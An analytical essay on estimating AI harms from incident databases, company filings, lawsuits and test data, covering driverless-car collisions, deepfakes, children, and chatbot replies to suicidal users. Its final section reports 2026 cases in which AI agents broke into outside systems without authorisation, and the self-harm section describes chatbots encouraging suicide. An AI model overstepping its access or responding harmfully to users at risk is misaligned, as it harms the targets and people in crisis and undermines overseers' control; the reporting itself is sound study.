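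The paper gives the DMV's monthly range as 0–22 but also states that there was at least one collision every month from January 2019. The range is probably 1–22, because the analysis labels any month without events "no evidenced occurrence" and none of the DMV's months has that label.

The paper also describes January 2019 to February 2025 as 85 months, but that period has only 74. Counting from January 2019, 85 months would end in January 2026, 11 months after AIID's driverless-car series stops. AIID had no entry in 46 of the 85 months, or 54%. If the researchers had no AIID data for 11 of those 46 months, the correct share is 35 of 74, or 47%, and the other results would also change somewhat.

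The paper doesn't calculate p, but its numbers allow a rough estimate. It counts 793 DMV collision reports. Spread evenly over 85 months, that is 9.3 a month, or about 450 over the four years from December 2020 to November 2024. AIID has 39 incidents for those four years, so p is about 9%. Using 74 months instead of 85 gives a p under 8%. Both figures are probably too high, because AIID's series includes some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas, whose drivers were supposed to be supervising them.

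Most of the collisions missing from AIID were presumably minor. Teoh and colleagues judged that 22% of driverless car crashes nationally might have been serious enough for a police report. If that share holds in California, and all of AIID's incidents were that serious, AIID would still have only about 40% of such crashes.

With p at 9%, a month with no AIID entries is very weak evidence that few collisions occurred. The zero-count formula rules out only totals above 3.0/0.09, or 33 collisions, and the worst month in the DMV's record had 22. A month with 22 collisions would have a 14% chance of producing no AIID entries. Lowering the upper bound on the average to about five collisions a month would take seven empty months in a row.

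The AIID series has 75 incidents in the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025, and this small number of entries is enough to explain most of the gaps. If entries arrived at random at that steady rate, 56% of months would be empty, and the actual share is 57%.

Where AIID has entries, their monthly counts hardly track the number of collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series is 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting AIID's series by two months to allow for slow reporting raises the correlation to 0.199, but it is not statistically significant at any shift of up to six months.

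Small numbers alone would weaken the correlation. If each collision had the same chance p of an entry, and monthly collisions had mean m and variance V, the expected correlation would be

r = √(pV / (pV + (1 − p)m)).

If m is 9.3 and the standard deviation is 5 (so V is 25), r is about 0.46. The standard deviation is a plausible guess for a series that peaks at 22. The observed r is much lower, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference over 85 months. AIID's entries therefore don't resemble a random 9% of collisions, and p must have varied from month to month.

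After Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions in the DMV's record fell to nearly zero, from six to eight a month. AIID recorded slightly more driverless-car incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The increase was not statistically significant, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to the burst of news coverage. Anyone who used AIID to judge whether the suspension had reduced crashes would have missed the reduction.

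The researchers also tested whether AIID could at least show the general state of the risk. They sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two records put the same month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is

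(0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062,

where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The empty months account for part of this, because they could never match. But even among the 39 months with an AIID entry, only 13 matched, when chance would have produced about 8.

Driverless-car researchers solved a similar problem by comparing only serious crashes, but AIID's data don't readily allow that. The severity field that Abraham and colleagues used reflects analysts' views of national-security impact. The analysts classed none of the 75 incidents as severe, even though the 75 include the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

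### What an informed reader can still learn

Abraham and colleagues accept that no automatic method can recover the risk from AIID's counts, but they argue that people who know the industry can still learn from reading the entries. To demonstrate this without the DMV's data, they first set aside the Teslas and a few small trials outside California. They then assume that a company rarely makes its cars more dangerous, so that the number of incidents depends mostly on how far the cars drive. They pick out three turning points from the articles: Waymo's first reported collision in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023.

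They report that these events identify two of the most important shifts in the DMV's series. The match is loose, because the nearest shifts their algorithm found in that series were in December 2021 and August 2023. The test also wasn't blind, because the readers already knew the industry's history and had seen the DMV's data. In a fair test, experts on some other technology would finish reading the articles before seeing the compulsory record.

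The assumption that cars don't become more dangerous also presupposes the answer to much of what a regulator would want to find out. As the paper acknowledges, its experts identified changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk. News reports can't show whether λ has changed, but they are still useful for showing that a company has started operating in a city, which gives a rough idea of exposure when nobody publishes mileage.

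There is no compulsory record of deepfakes to check the database against, so the researchers used proxies. They predicted the monthly number of AIID incidents from a smooth trend, web searches for "deepfake", and the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where developers share software. They then looked for lasting changes in the part of the counts that the model did not explain. They found a step up in March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged, and incidents stayed above the earlier level for the remaining 43 months.

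The step increase in recorded incidents remained under every change made to the model's settings. The paper concludes that the signal is robust enough to be one input to an expert's judgement. But a lasting rise in p, the probability that an incident is recorded, would produce the same pattern. If journalists and AIID's contributors became more alert to deepfakes in 2022, the GitHub and search data might not show it. The model gives weak evidence of such an effect. Incidents were 88% more frequent when searches were one standard deviation higher, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

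### Tracing incidents into company filings

News coverage is patchy, so official company filings are a possible second source. American listed companies must publish annual and quarterly reports (Forms 10-K and 10-Q) and announce major events on Form 8-K. Chincholikar and Chawla checked whether incidents already in AIID appeared in these filings over the following 12 months.

Of the 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026, 398 had no identifiable organisation listed in AIID, only individuals or generic actors. Another 400 involved organisations that couldn't be matched to a company with enough confidence, and a further 243 involved private companies, which don't file such reports. Removing foreign and delisted companies left 307 incidents at 21 companies. Alphabet and Meta accounted for more than half of those incidents.

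| Closest match in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General warnings about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

An investor could have identified seven of the 307 incidents from the filings (2.3%, 95% interval 0.9% to 4.6%). The disclosed cases tended to involve large losses or formal legal proceedings. Zillow, an online property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise. Only 84 of the 278 general warnings covered both the type of technology and the type of harm involved in the incident.

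Most of the other 300 incidents were not underreported in the strict sense, because companies only have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. An error that badly hurts one person may not matter to the finances of a company the size of Alphabet. Of the 42 incidents that the researchers rated as severe, two were identifiable in the filings. That rate isn't detectably different from the rate for milder incidents, but with seven disclosures, only a very large difference would be detectable.

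The researchers may also have missed some disclosures, since they relied mainly on keyword searches. To check, they read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents without a disclosure and found none. They give an upper bound of 7.2% on the share missed, close to what the rule of three gives for 40 cases. However, only 20 of the 40 came from the 278 incidents with general warnings, and the rest came from the small group with nothing related. For the 278 alone, the bound is about 14%, or 39 incidents. The audit alone therefore can't rule out a total of 46 disclosures, or 15% of the sample, though the filings would still omit at least 85% of the incidents.

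The study can't be used to estimate how many incidents AIID lacks, because it searched only for incidents already in AIID. Capture–recapture would need a separate search of the filings, and even then the two lists wouldn't be independent, since a $478 million loss draws the attention of both journalists and securities lawyers.

### Harms that rarely make the news

The California collisions missing from AIID belong to a class of harm that it does contain, but some other classes hardly enter incident databases at all. Li and colleagues point out that both AIID and AIAAIC define an incident as a single event, and that AIAAIC also requires it to be sudden. A gradual loss of critical thinking among people who rely on chatbots is not a single event, so contributors have no incident to submit.

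Other harms remain private or concealed. People who use AI against the rules at work or university have reason to hide it, and companies have little incentive to publicise faults they find while developing a product. Striking stories that the public already understands, such as deepfake impersonations, are probably overrepresented.

Relying on news reports can distort conclusions about who gets hurt. Li and colleagues found that most of their 499 incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system, often because someone had used it maliciously against them. But they note that dependence, isolation and other cumulative harms probably fall mostly on users. An unknown part of the difference between users and non-users may therefore come from which harms journalists can report.

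The same difficulty affects the largest collection of incidents involving children. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues combined 1,331 incidents, with 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. The reports allowed them to assign a main harm to the individual child in 1,219 of these. The most common harms were sexualisation (316 incidents) and sexual exploitation (131). Addiction or compulsive use was the main harm in 79.

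Jiao and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of how often the harms occur, because dependence and similar harms build up in private and rarely produce an event to report. The true order could easily be the reverse. If one in ten cases of sexualisation reached the databases, but only one in 10,000 cases of compulsive use, the true numbers would be 3,160 and 790,000. Nobody knows the actual values of p, but they could plausibly differ this much between a crime that involves the police and a habit that a family may never mention outside the home.

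Harms can also be public without anyone attributing them to AI. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, by Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, gives the example of 5 August 2024, when Japanese and American share prices plunged. It cites the International Monetary Fund as linking the fall to algorithmic trading, but the AI incident database had no entry for it. Whether it should have one is debatable, since not all trading algorithms use AI and many other things move share prices, and an editor can't decide from news coverage alone.

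Language also limits what AIID records. A harm covered only by a local newspaper in Swahili or Bengali can enter AIID only if a contributor finds the article and understands it. Most local stories never reach an international audience. One of the best-known cases in the children's collection, in which pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, circulated fake nude pictures of classmates, did so through agencies such as Reuters. Few entries from a country may therefore mean that AI causes little harm there, that people there use it less, or that contributors don't read its press.

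### The chance that the next entry is a new kind of harm

Statisticians have a method for estimating how much of a population they have yet to see. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed it during their wartime codebreaking, and ecologists now use it for species. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next recorded event belongs to a new class is

f₁/n,

where n is the number of events recorded so far and f₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once.

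Suppose a database has 200 entries, of which 90 are deepfake scams, 60 are car crashes, 25 are wrongful arrests and 19 are faulty medical notes. The other six are each the only entry of their kind. The estimated chance that the next entry will be of a kind not yet in the database is 6/200, or about 3%. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that, by chance, have not appeared at all.

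To see why the formula works, let qᵢ be the chance that any given entry belongs to class i. The class is missing from the first n entries with probability (1 − qᵢ)^n, so the chance that the next entry is new is

Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^n.

The expected number of classes seen exactly once is Σ nqᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives

Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^(n−1),

which differs from the first sum only by one in the exponent. When n is large, the two are almost equal, and the analyst doesn't need to know any of the qᵢ or even how many classes exist.

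We can calculate the estimate for the children's collection. Its 1,219 coded incidents fall into 11 broad categories of individual harm, only one of which, harm to reputation, has a single incident. The estimate is therefore 1/1,219, or 0.08%, but it relies on a count of just one category. If we treat that count as Poisson, Hanley's numerator of 4.74 gives an upper bound of about 0.4%. With either figure, the databases appear to have already captured practically every kind of harm that AI does to children.

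That conclusion would be wrong because the researchers worked from a fixed list of 11 categories, and every one already has an incident, so a twelfth can't appear unless somebody rewrites the list. If the categories were narrower, more of them would probably have a single incident, and the estimate would rise. The formula also assumes that future entries will have the same mix as past ones. Reports of harm to children accelerated after 2022 as new AI products spread, and a calculation based on older entries could not have accounted for products that didn't exist yet.

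The most serious limitation is that a class of harm with no chance of being reported adds nothing to either sum, however common the harm is. This would be true even if the list were perfect and the world did not change. The chance qᵢ refers to recorded events, so it is proportional to the number of events in the class times their reporting probability pᵢ. If pᵢ is zero, qᵢ is also zero.

In the example with 200 entries, suppose that 10,000 people have also become harmfully dependent on chatbots. If one in 10,000 of these cases reached the database, we would expect one entry, and this class of harm could well be among the six seen once. If none reached it, the estimate would still be 3%, even though the missing class had fifty times as many cases as all the recorded classes together.

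Jiao and colleagues assigned no incidents to 14 of the narrower types of individual harm on their list. Some of these gaps come from the coding, which allowed only one such harm per incident, so a child's anxiety might go unrecorded if the same incident involved a more conspicuous harm. But one of the 14, desensitisation, is hard to find in news reports because a child becomes indifferent to violent material slowly, with no single event for a journalist to report. Another thousand news stories might contain no case either. Researchers would have to examine or survey a sample of children to find out how common it is.

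## Chatbots and self-harm

Conversations with chatbots about suicide are private, like the slow harms that news databases miss, but the company that runs the chatbot has a copy. For 2025, AIID contains 12 entries in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Based on data from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, an estimated 4 million or so such conversations took place in the United States that year. Underreporting explains only part of this gap, because journalists mostly write about people who died or were hurt, whereas the estimate counts inadequate replies, nearly all of which nobody saw except the user and the company.

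### What OpenAI's 0.15% measures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the first large-scale figures. The company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users each week write something that explicitly suggests they may be planning or intending suicide. Platformer calculated that this is 1.2 million people, based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The two figures can't be combined because the second uses a looser definition.

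To produce these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign of risk, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and used a detection system to flag real conversations. It warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results when the event is so rare. If a share π of users is truly at risk, and the system flags a share s of them and a share f of everyone else, the measured share is

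πs + (1 − π)f.

If the system catches 80% of users at risk and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, a measured share of 0.15% implies a true share of only 0.06%, because most of the flags are false. If it never flags anyone wrongly but misses half of those at risk, the true share is 0.30%. OpenAI discusses the trade-off between missed cases and false flags in a footnote but doesn't publish the rate of either. It adds that later measurements may not be comparable because its methods will change.

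The figure is also weekly, so it doesn't show how many people are affected in a year. The annual number could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people have such conversations every week, to 62 million, if they are different people each week. Platformer, citing the National Alliance on Mental Illness, reports that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The 0.15% can't be compared with that figure, which covers a whole year, a single age group and thoughts rather than plans.

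Newer figures are scarce. In September 2026, NPR (2026) was still relying on the October 2025 data. Chakarian (2026) writes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that the following month OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes how well the company's chatbot, Claude, responds in tests about suicide, but doesn't give the share of users at risk.

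### From weekly users to inadequate replies

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), uses OpenAI's figures to estimate how often chatbots respond badly. Their method starts with a "monitoring question" that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. Here the exposure is a conversation in which an American seeks a chatbot's support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The conversation counts as harm if the chatbot encourages those thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them. They compared the calendar years 2024 and 2025.

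The estimate of chatbot users starts with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, who numbered 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them are American. Dividing the American count by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI services, which fell from about 75% to about 60%, extends it to all chatbots. This gives about 34 million weekly users in the United States at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025.

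The second number is implausibly high. According to the paper's appendix, about 249 million American adults use the internet, so nearly all of them would have to use a chatbot every week. Double counting probably inflated the number, since someone who uses both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini appears in the traffic of both.

The researchers then assumed that 0.15% of all these users have a relevant conversation each week. On average, about 51 million people used chatbots each week in 2024, which gives 77,000 relevant conversations a week and 4 million over the year.

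The last step uses the share of replies that were inadequate. Based on OpenAI's test results, the researchers assumed this share was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update. The 2025 figures below are a reconstruction that assumes the number of users grew steadily from 72 million in January.

| Period | Relevant conversations, millions | Assumed inadequate share | Inadequate, millions |
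|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 | 60% | 2.4 |
| January–July 2025 | 5.4 | 60% | 3.2 |
| August–September 2025 | 2.5 | 20% | 0.5 |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 | 8% | 0.4 |
| All of 2025 | 12.3 | 33% | 4.1 |

These totals match the published ones of 2.4 million inadequate conversations out of 4 million in 2024 and 4 million out of 12 million in 2025.

"Conversation" is a loose term here, because OpenAI counted users per week. A person who talks to ChatGPT about suicide every day for a week counts once, and a person who does so in each of twenty weeks counts twenty times. OpenAI's standard for replies is also stricter than the one in the monitoring question, because a reply that doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines may still discourage suicide.

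### What the incident databases added

Mengesha and colleagues intended to use the incident databases as a lower bound, reasoning that actual harm can't be less than recorded harm. They had a language model search AIID for entries that fitted the question. It found two for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 2025 entries describe individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three others report safety tests in which researchers provoked bad replies, and three are general accounts of the problem.

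The language model also estimated how many instances of harm each entry represented. For 2025 its estimates totaled between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all from two of the general accounts. One was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. That number isn't evidence that chatbot replies were inadequate, and it isn't independent of the estimate it was supposed to check.

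The OECD's automated monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general accounts, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Treating the raw entries as a trend would have implied a nearly tenfold increase in harm.

### The four tiers and the verdict

The framework assigns every estimate to one of four tiers based on its evidence. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports. At Tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources, as in the chatbot estimate. At Tier 3, experts give a plausible range. At Tier 4, the analyst abstains because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. Confidence in the final result is the same as confidence in the weakest estimate used. Under these rules, Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify the trends in AI-enabled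 cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams.

The paper rates chatbots and self-harm as "Mitigating", with medium confidence. Relevant conversations tripled and inadequate ones grew by a factor of 1.7, so harm per conversation fell while total harm rose. The paper gives the change in harm per conversation as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but the fraction is upside down, and 1.7/3 is about 0.57. The less rounded totals in the table give 0.55, so the mistake may be only in how the calculation was written.

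The paper attaches weights to the possible verdicts: 58.6% for Mitigating, 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating, in which harm per conversation also rises. The researchers guessed that each harm total could be wrong by a factor of two and each conversation total by a factor of 1.5, then simulated the consequences. Under these guesses, the probability that harm per conversation fell is about 82%, and the probability that it rose is 14%. The weights for Mitigating and Escalating are lower than these probabilities because the procedure then moves weight to Unclassifiable according to how evenly the simulations divide between a rise and a fall.

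### If the 0.15% is wrong

OpenAI measured the 0.15% share once, in 2025, and the estimate applies it to both 2024 and 2025. If the true share in 2024 was different, the number of relevant conversations and the number of inadequate ones change by the same factor, so harm per relevant conversation stays the same. The estimated rise in total harm is less certain. If the share fell from 0.26% in 2024 to 0.15% in 2025, total harm did not rise. If it was 0.05% in 2024, perhaps because early users mostly wanted help with work, total harm rose fivefold.

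A survey cited in the paper suggests slower growth. In December 2025, 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice as many as in 2024. If conversations about suicide also doubled instead of tripling, the total number of inadequate ones rose by only about 11%.

The conclusion that harm per conversation fell depends almost entirely on the assumed shares of inadequate replies, which come from tests that OpenAI deliberately made difficult. OpenAI says the error rates do not represent average traffic. The rates also vary between its tests. On one set of more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, the August version of GPT-5 failed 23% of the time and the October version 9%. On the self-harm intent test in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the same versions failed 12.6% and 6.7% of the time.

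Anthropic's results show how much the type of test matters. These are the shares of inappropriate responses from two of its models:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A single message with clear risk | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| A longer simulated conversation | 44% | 14% |
| Taking over a real conversation that had already become concerning | 64% | 9% |

If the older model's failure rates held across the 4 million conversations of 2024, between 110,000 and 2.6 million of them would have been inadequate. The improvement from one model to the next also ranges from 50% to 86%, so a trend based on test scores isn't reliable either.

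OpenAI's clinical reviewers found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from its predecessor, GPT-4o, whereas the assumed fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%. If the October model failed 9% of the time and the August model 23%, a 52% reduction implies that GPT-4o failed about 19% of the time. There would then have been about 750,000 inadequate conversations in 2024 and 2 million in 2025, and harm per conversation would have fallen by only 14%. With the same guesses about error, the paper's procedure would put 79% of the weight on Unclassifiable and would no longer support the verdict. This version uses the same source, but it isn't a better estimate because it mixes tests that used different conversations.

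### If companion apps are different

The estimate treats every chatbot as if it were ChatGPT. Companion apps, on which users talk to invented characters, have far fewer users but are popular with teenagers. Character.AI, the largest, had 45 million monthly users in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues note that these apps are designed to agree with users, and that most of the widely reported suicides linked to chatbots involved teenagers.

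Suppose companion apps account for 5% of weekly users, 1.5% of those users have a relevant conversation each week, and the apps responded inadequately 60% of the time in both years. The total for 2025 then rises from 4.1 million to 7.6 million, with about half of it on companion apps. Harm per conversation across all chatbots still falls, but by 29% instead of 45%, and it doesn't fall on companion apps.

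General-purpose chatbots may also differ from one another. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. It found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm and maintained its response when they pushed back. In October 2026, the same organisation found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

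### Why the estimate says little about deaths

An inadequate reply doesn't necessarily lead to a suicide attempt, and most attempts aren't fatal. Estimating deaths from the number of inadequate replies requires knowing d, the amount by which one inadequate conversation raises the chance that the person dies. If d is one in a million, the 4 million inadequate conversations in 2025 led to four deaths. If it is one in 10,000, they led to 400. Nobody has measured d, and a range from one in 10 million to one in 10,000 seems at least as defensible as a narrower one. That range spans three orders of magnitude, so the framework's rule would be to abstain from estimating deaths.

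Good replies may also prevent deaths. If one in 100,000 of the 4 million inadequate conversations caused a death and one in 100,000 of the other 8 million prevented one, chatbots would have caused 40 deaths and prevented 80. A modest change in either probability would reverse the balance. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis must consider net harm, but p for prevented deaths is practically zero because nobody files an incident report when a person decides to stay alive after talking to a chatbot.

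Comparing observed with expected cases worked for vaccines and blood clots, but it fails here because the expected number is so large. By the end of 2025, ChatGPT had about 153 million weekly users in the United States. At 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, which is close to the recent American rate, about 21,000 of these users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. The clotting investigators could examine the two weeks after an injection, but weekly ChatGPT users are always within a week of their last conversation, so nearly every suicide among them follows recent use.

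National statistics can't settle the matter either. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate of its American users by 1%, it would cause about 210 deaths a year. The country has roughly 48,000 suicides a year, and even if the underlying rate stayed the same, chance alone would make that total vary by about 220 (one standard deviation), so a 1% increase or reduction among users would be hard to detect.

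### Lawsuits as a record of deaths

Most public evidence about individual deaths comes from lawsuits. Kazinform's *California parents file lawsuit against OpenAI following son’s death* describes the suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, as probably the first wrongful-death claim against OpenAI. Later suits concern the deaths of Alice Carrier (Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI*), Austin Gordon (CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*) and Mathias Habib (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026).

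| Person and age | Death | Lawsuit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16 | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 months |
| Alice Carrier, 19 | July 2025 | June 2026 | 11 months |
| Austin Gordon, 40 | November 2025 | January 2026 | 2 months |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | April 2026 | October 2026 | 6 months |

Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* mentions four more wrongful-death suits from November 2025. If all four concern suicides, as the coverage suggests, OpenAI had faced at least eight wrongful-death suits over suicides by late 2026. This minimum comes from press reports and excludes suits against other companies, such as those over teenagers' suicides that Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026.

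Other suits against OpenAI involve different classes of harm, so a combined count would not measure any particular kind of harm. Examples include suits over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, a mass shooting at Florida State University, and an alleged plan to poison a husband, who survived. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* describes the death of a woman with epilepsy who had stopped taking her medication.

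Eight suits can't be turned into a rate, because relatives sue only if they find the conversations, blame them for the death and find a lawyer. The same two legal organisations brought the November 2025 cases and represent the Habib family, so the count partly depends on how many cases they can take on. Publicity probably encourages further suits, as it did with vaccine reports. The count also leaves out suits that haven't been filed yet. If the four delays in the table are typical, only half of the suits over deaths in May 2026 would have been filed by mid-October.

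Some relatives never learn that a chatbot was involved. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If nobody had read her conversations, her death would have appeared in every record as a suicide with no connection to AI.

A filed suit doesn't establish causation. In the Raine case, OpenAI denied the allegations and attributed any harm to the user's misuse of ChatGPT. According to the Habib family's account, police investigators identified long philosophical discussions with an AI as a contributing factor. "Contributing" could mean that a chatbot encouraged a person who would otherwise have lived, failed to interrupt an existing plan, or was merely where the person wrote about it. Only the first is clearly an added death,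 though the second is also one if a better reply would have saved the person.

### Records that would yield a death rate

Clinical research has not filled this gap. The studies that Mengesha and colleagues collected are surveys of how people use AI, and none followed users to count suicide attempts or deaths. One found that 35% of American adults under 50 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support, and another found that 12% of teenagers used AI companions for emotional support.

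The most direct approach would be to search actively, starting from deaths. Coroners could take a random sample of suicides and, with the families' consent, examine each person's conversations with chatbots. If they found no chatbot encouraging suicide in 1,000 cases, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.3% of suicides, or about 144 a year in the United States. If they found encouragement in ten cases, the estimate would be 480 a year, with a 95% interval from about 230 to 880. Deleted conversations and refusals by families would make these figures too low. The figures would also include every death that followed encouragement, even if the encouragement made no difference.

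Measuring the difference requires a comparison group. When a company releases a safer model to some users before others, researchers could link both groups to death records. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in suicides, they would need about 350 deaths in one group and 280 in the other. If one in 1,000 users with explicit signs of suicidal planning died during the study, each group would need about 350,000 such users. OpenAI's figures imply around 230,000 of them in the United States each week, so there are enough people for a study. The difficulty is that someone would have to link extremely private conversations to names and death certificates.

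Letting outsiders study samples of conversations would be less intrusive. In a pilot, Anthropic gave external partners analyses of consumer-plan users' conversations with Claude from a fixed period in April and May 2026. Its staff reviewed every result for quality, privacy and safety before sharing it. Applied to self-harm, this method could replace test scores with a measured share of inadequate replies in ordinary use. It would not show what happened to people after they closed the app.

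### When a company tells somebody else

A company may notice and record a dangerous conversation without telling anyone outside. Kazinform reports that OpenAI's policy in August 2025 was to review conversations that involved a risk of harm to others and possibly refer them to the police if the danger was imminent. The company was improving access to emergency services and expert help for people in crisis, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

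The Tumbler Ridge case shows that the word "imminent" can exclude warning signs that precede a fatal attack. In February 2026, an 18-year-old carried out a fatal school shooting in the British Columbia town. OpenAI later said it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content and had considered informing the Canadian police, but decided against it because it saw no credible or imminent plan. The company therefore had the warning signs on record about eight months before the attack, but no public record contained them.

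One case can't show that OpenAI's threshold for referring accounts to the police was far too high. Suppose reviewers ban 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and five of their owners later attack someone. Referring every account would send the police 2,000 names for each attacker. If reviewers banned only 100 accounts and five owners still attacked someone, it would be 20 names. The public almost never hears about a banned account unless an attack follows, so people can't tell from news reports which situation is closer to the truth. To find out, OpenAI would have to publish how many accounts it flags, bans and refers, and someone would have to learn what their owners did next.

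OpenAI has since introduced a different kind of referral for self-harm. Parents can receive alerts about a teenager's linked account, though Chakarian covers a report that found these safeguards had failed to alert parents. In May 2026, OpenAI added Trusted Contact, which lets an adult nominate someone for the company to notify. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, trained staff review each case and notify the contact only if they see a serious risk of self-harm. The contact doesn't receive a transcript. Anthropic also has procedures for concerns raised by users or third parties, and considers how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is.

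The number of Trusted Contact notices would be a poor measure of how many people are in danger. A notice is sent only if the user signed up in advance, the system detected the risk and the reviewers agreed. If 5% of users had signed up, the system caught 80% of serious cases and reviewers confirmed half of those, only 2% of serious cases would lead to a notice. NPR found that the app didn't mention the feature to a new user, and that the chatbot at first failed to recognise it when asked. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. If OpenAI promoted the feature and sign-ups rose from 5% to 20%, notices would quadruple even if the number of people at risk stayed the same.

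## AI agents that acted without authorisation in 2026

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by itself, running programs and often using the internet. Its developer usually logs each run, so if an agent accesses someone else's computers without authorisation, the developer has a record of it. By 1 July 2026, agents had gained such access in at least four episodes that companies later disclosed or confirmed. None was public yet, mainly because hardly anyone had searched the logs.

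### What was public on 1 July

The first of the cases below to become public was an AI agent's intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, dates the disclosure to 16 July. Hugging Face had detected the agent largely with its own AI-based defences. On 21 July, Hugging Face and OpenAI jointly attributed the intrusion to OpenAI's models.

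Anthropic then looked through 141,006 of its past test runs. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which its models had gained access to outside organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic disclosed all three on 30 July.

Other cases from earlier in the year emerged in September. OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership knew for weeks before saying anything publicly. Google confirmed a case from May. An OpenAI agent had also entered an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, and by the end of September *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (YAC News, 2026) had reported a forensic investigation in Australia.

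| Case | Event began | Discovered | Public | Delay, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring | Weeks before disclosure | By 7 September | About 145 |
| Three breaches (Anthropic) | April, for the earliest | July, by searching old runs | 30 July | About 106 |
| Google | May | By September | September | About 123 |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | September | About 89 |
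| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9 July | By 16 July, by the target | 16 July | 7 |
| UK government tests (Anthropic and OpenAI models) | 25 July | 28 July, by security monitoring | 4 August | 10 |
| Training run (OpenAI) | 20 September | Within minutes, by monitoring | By 25 September | 5 |
| Epoch AI's website (agents run by Trajectory Labs) | 20 October | By the target | By 16 November | 27 |

(The delays use the middle of the month where only the month is known, and mid-April for "spring".)

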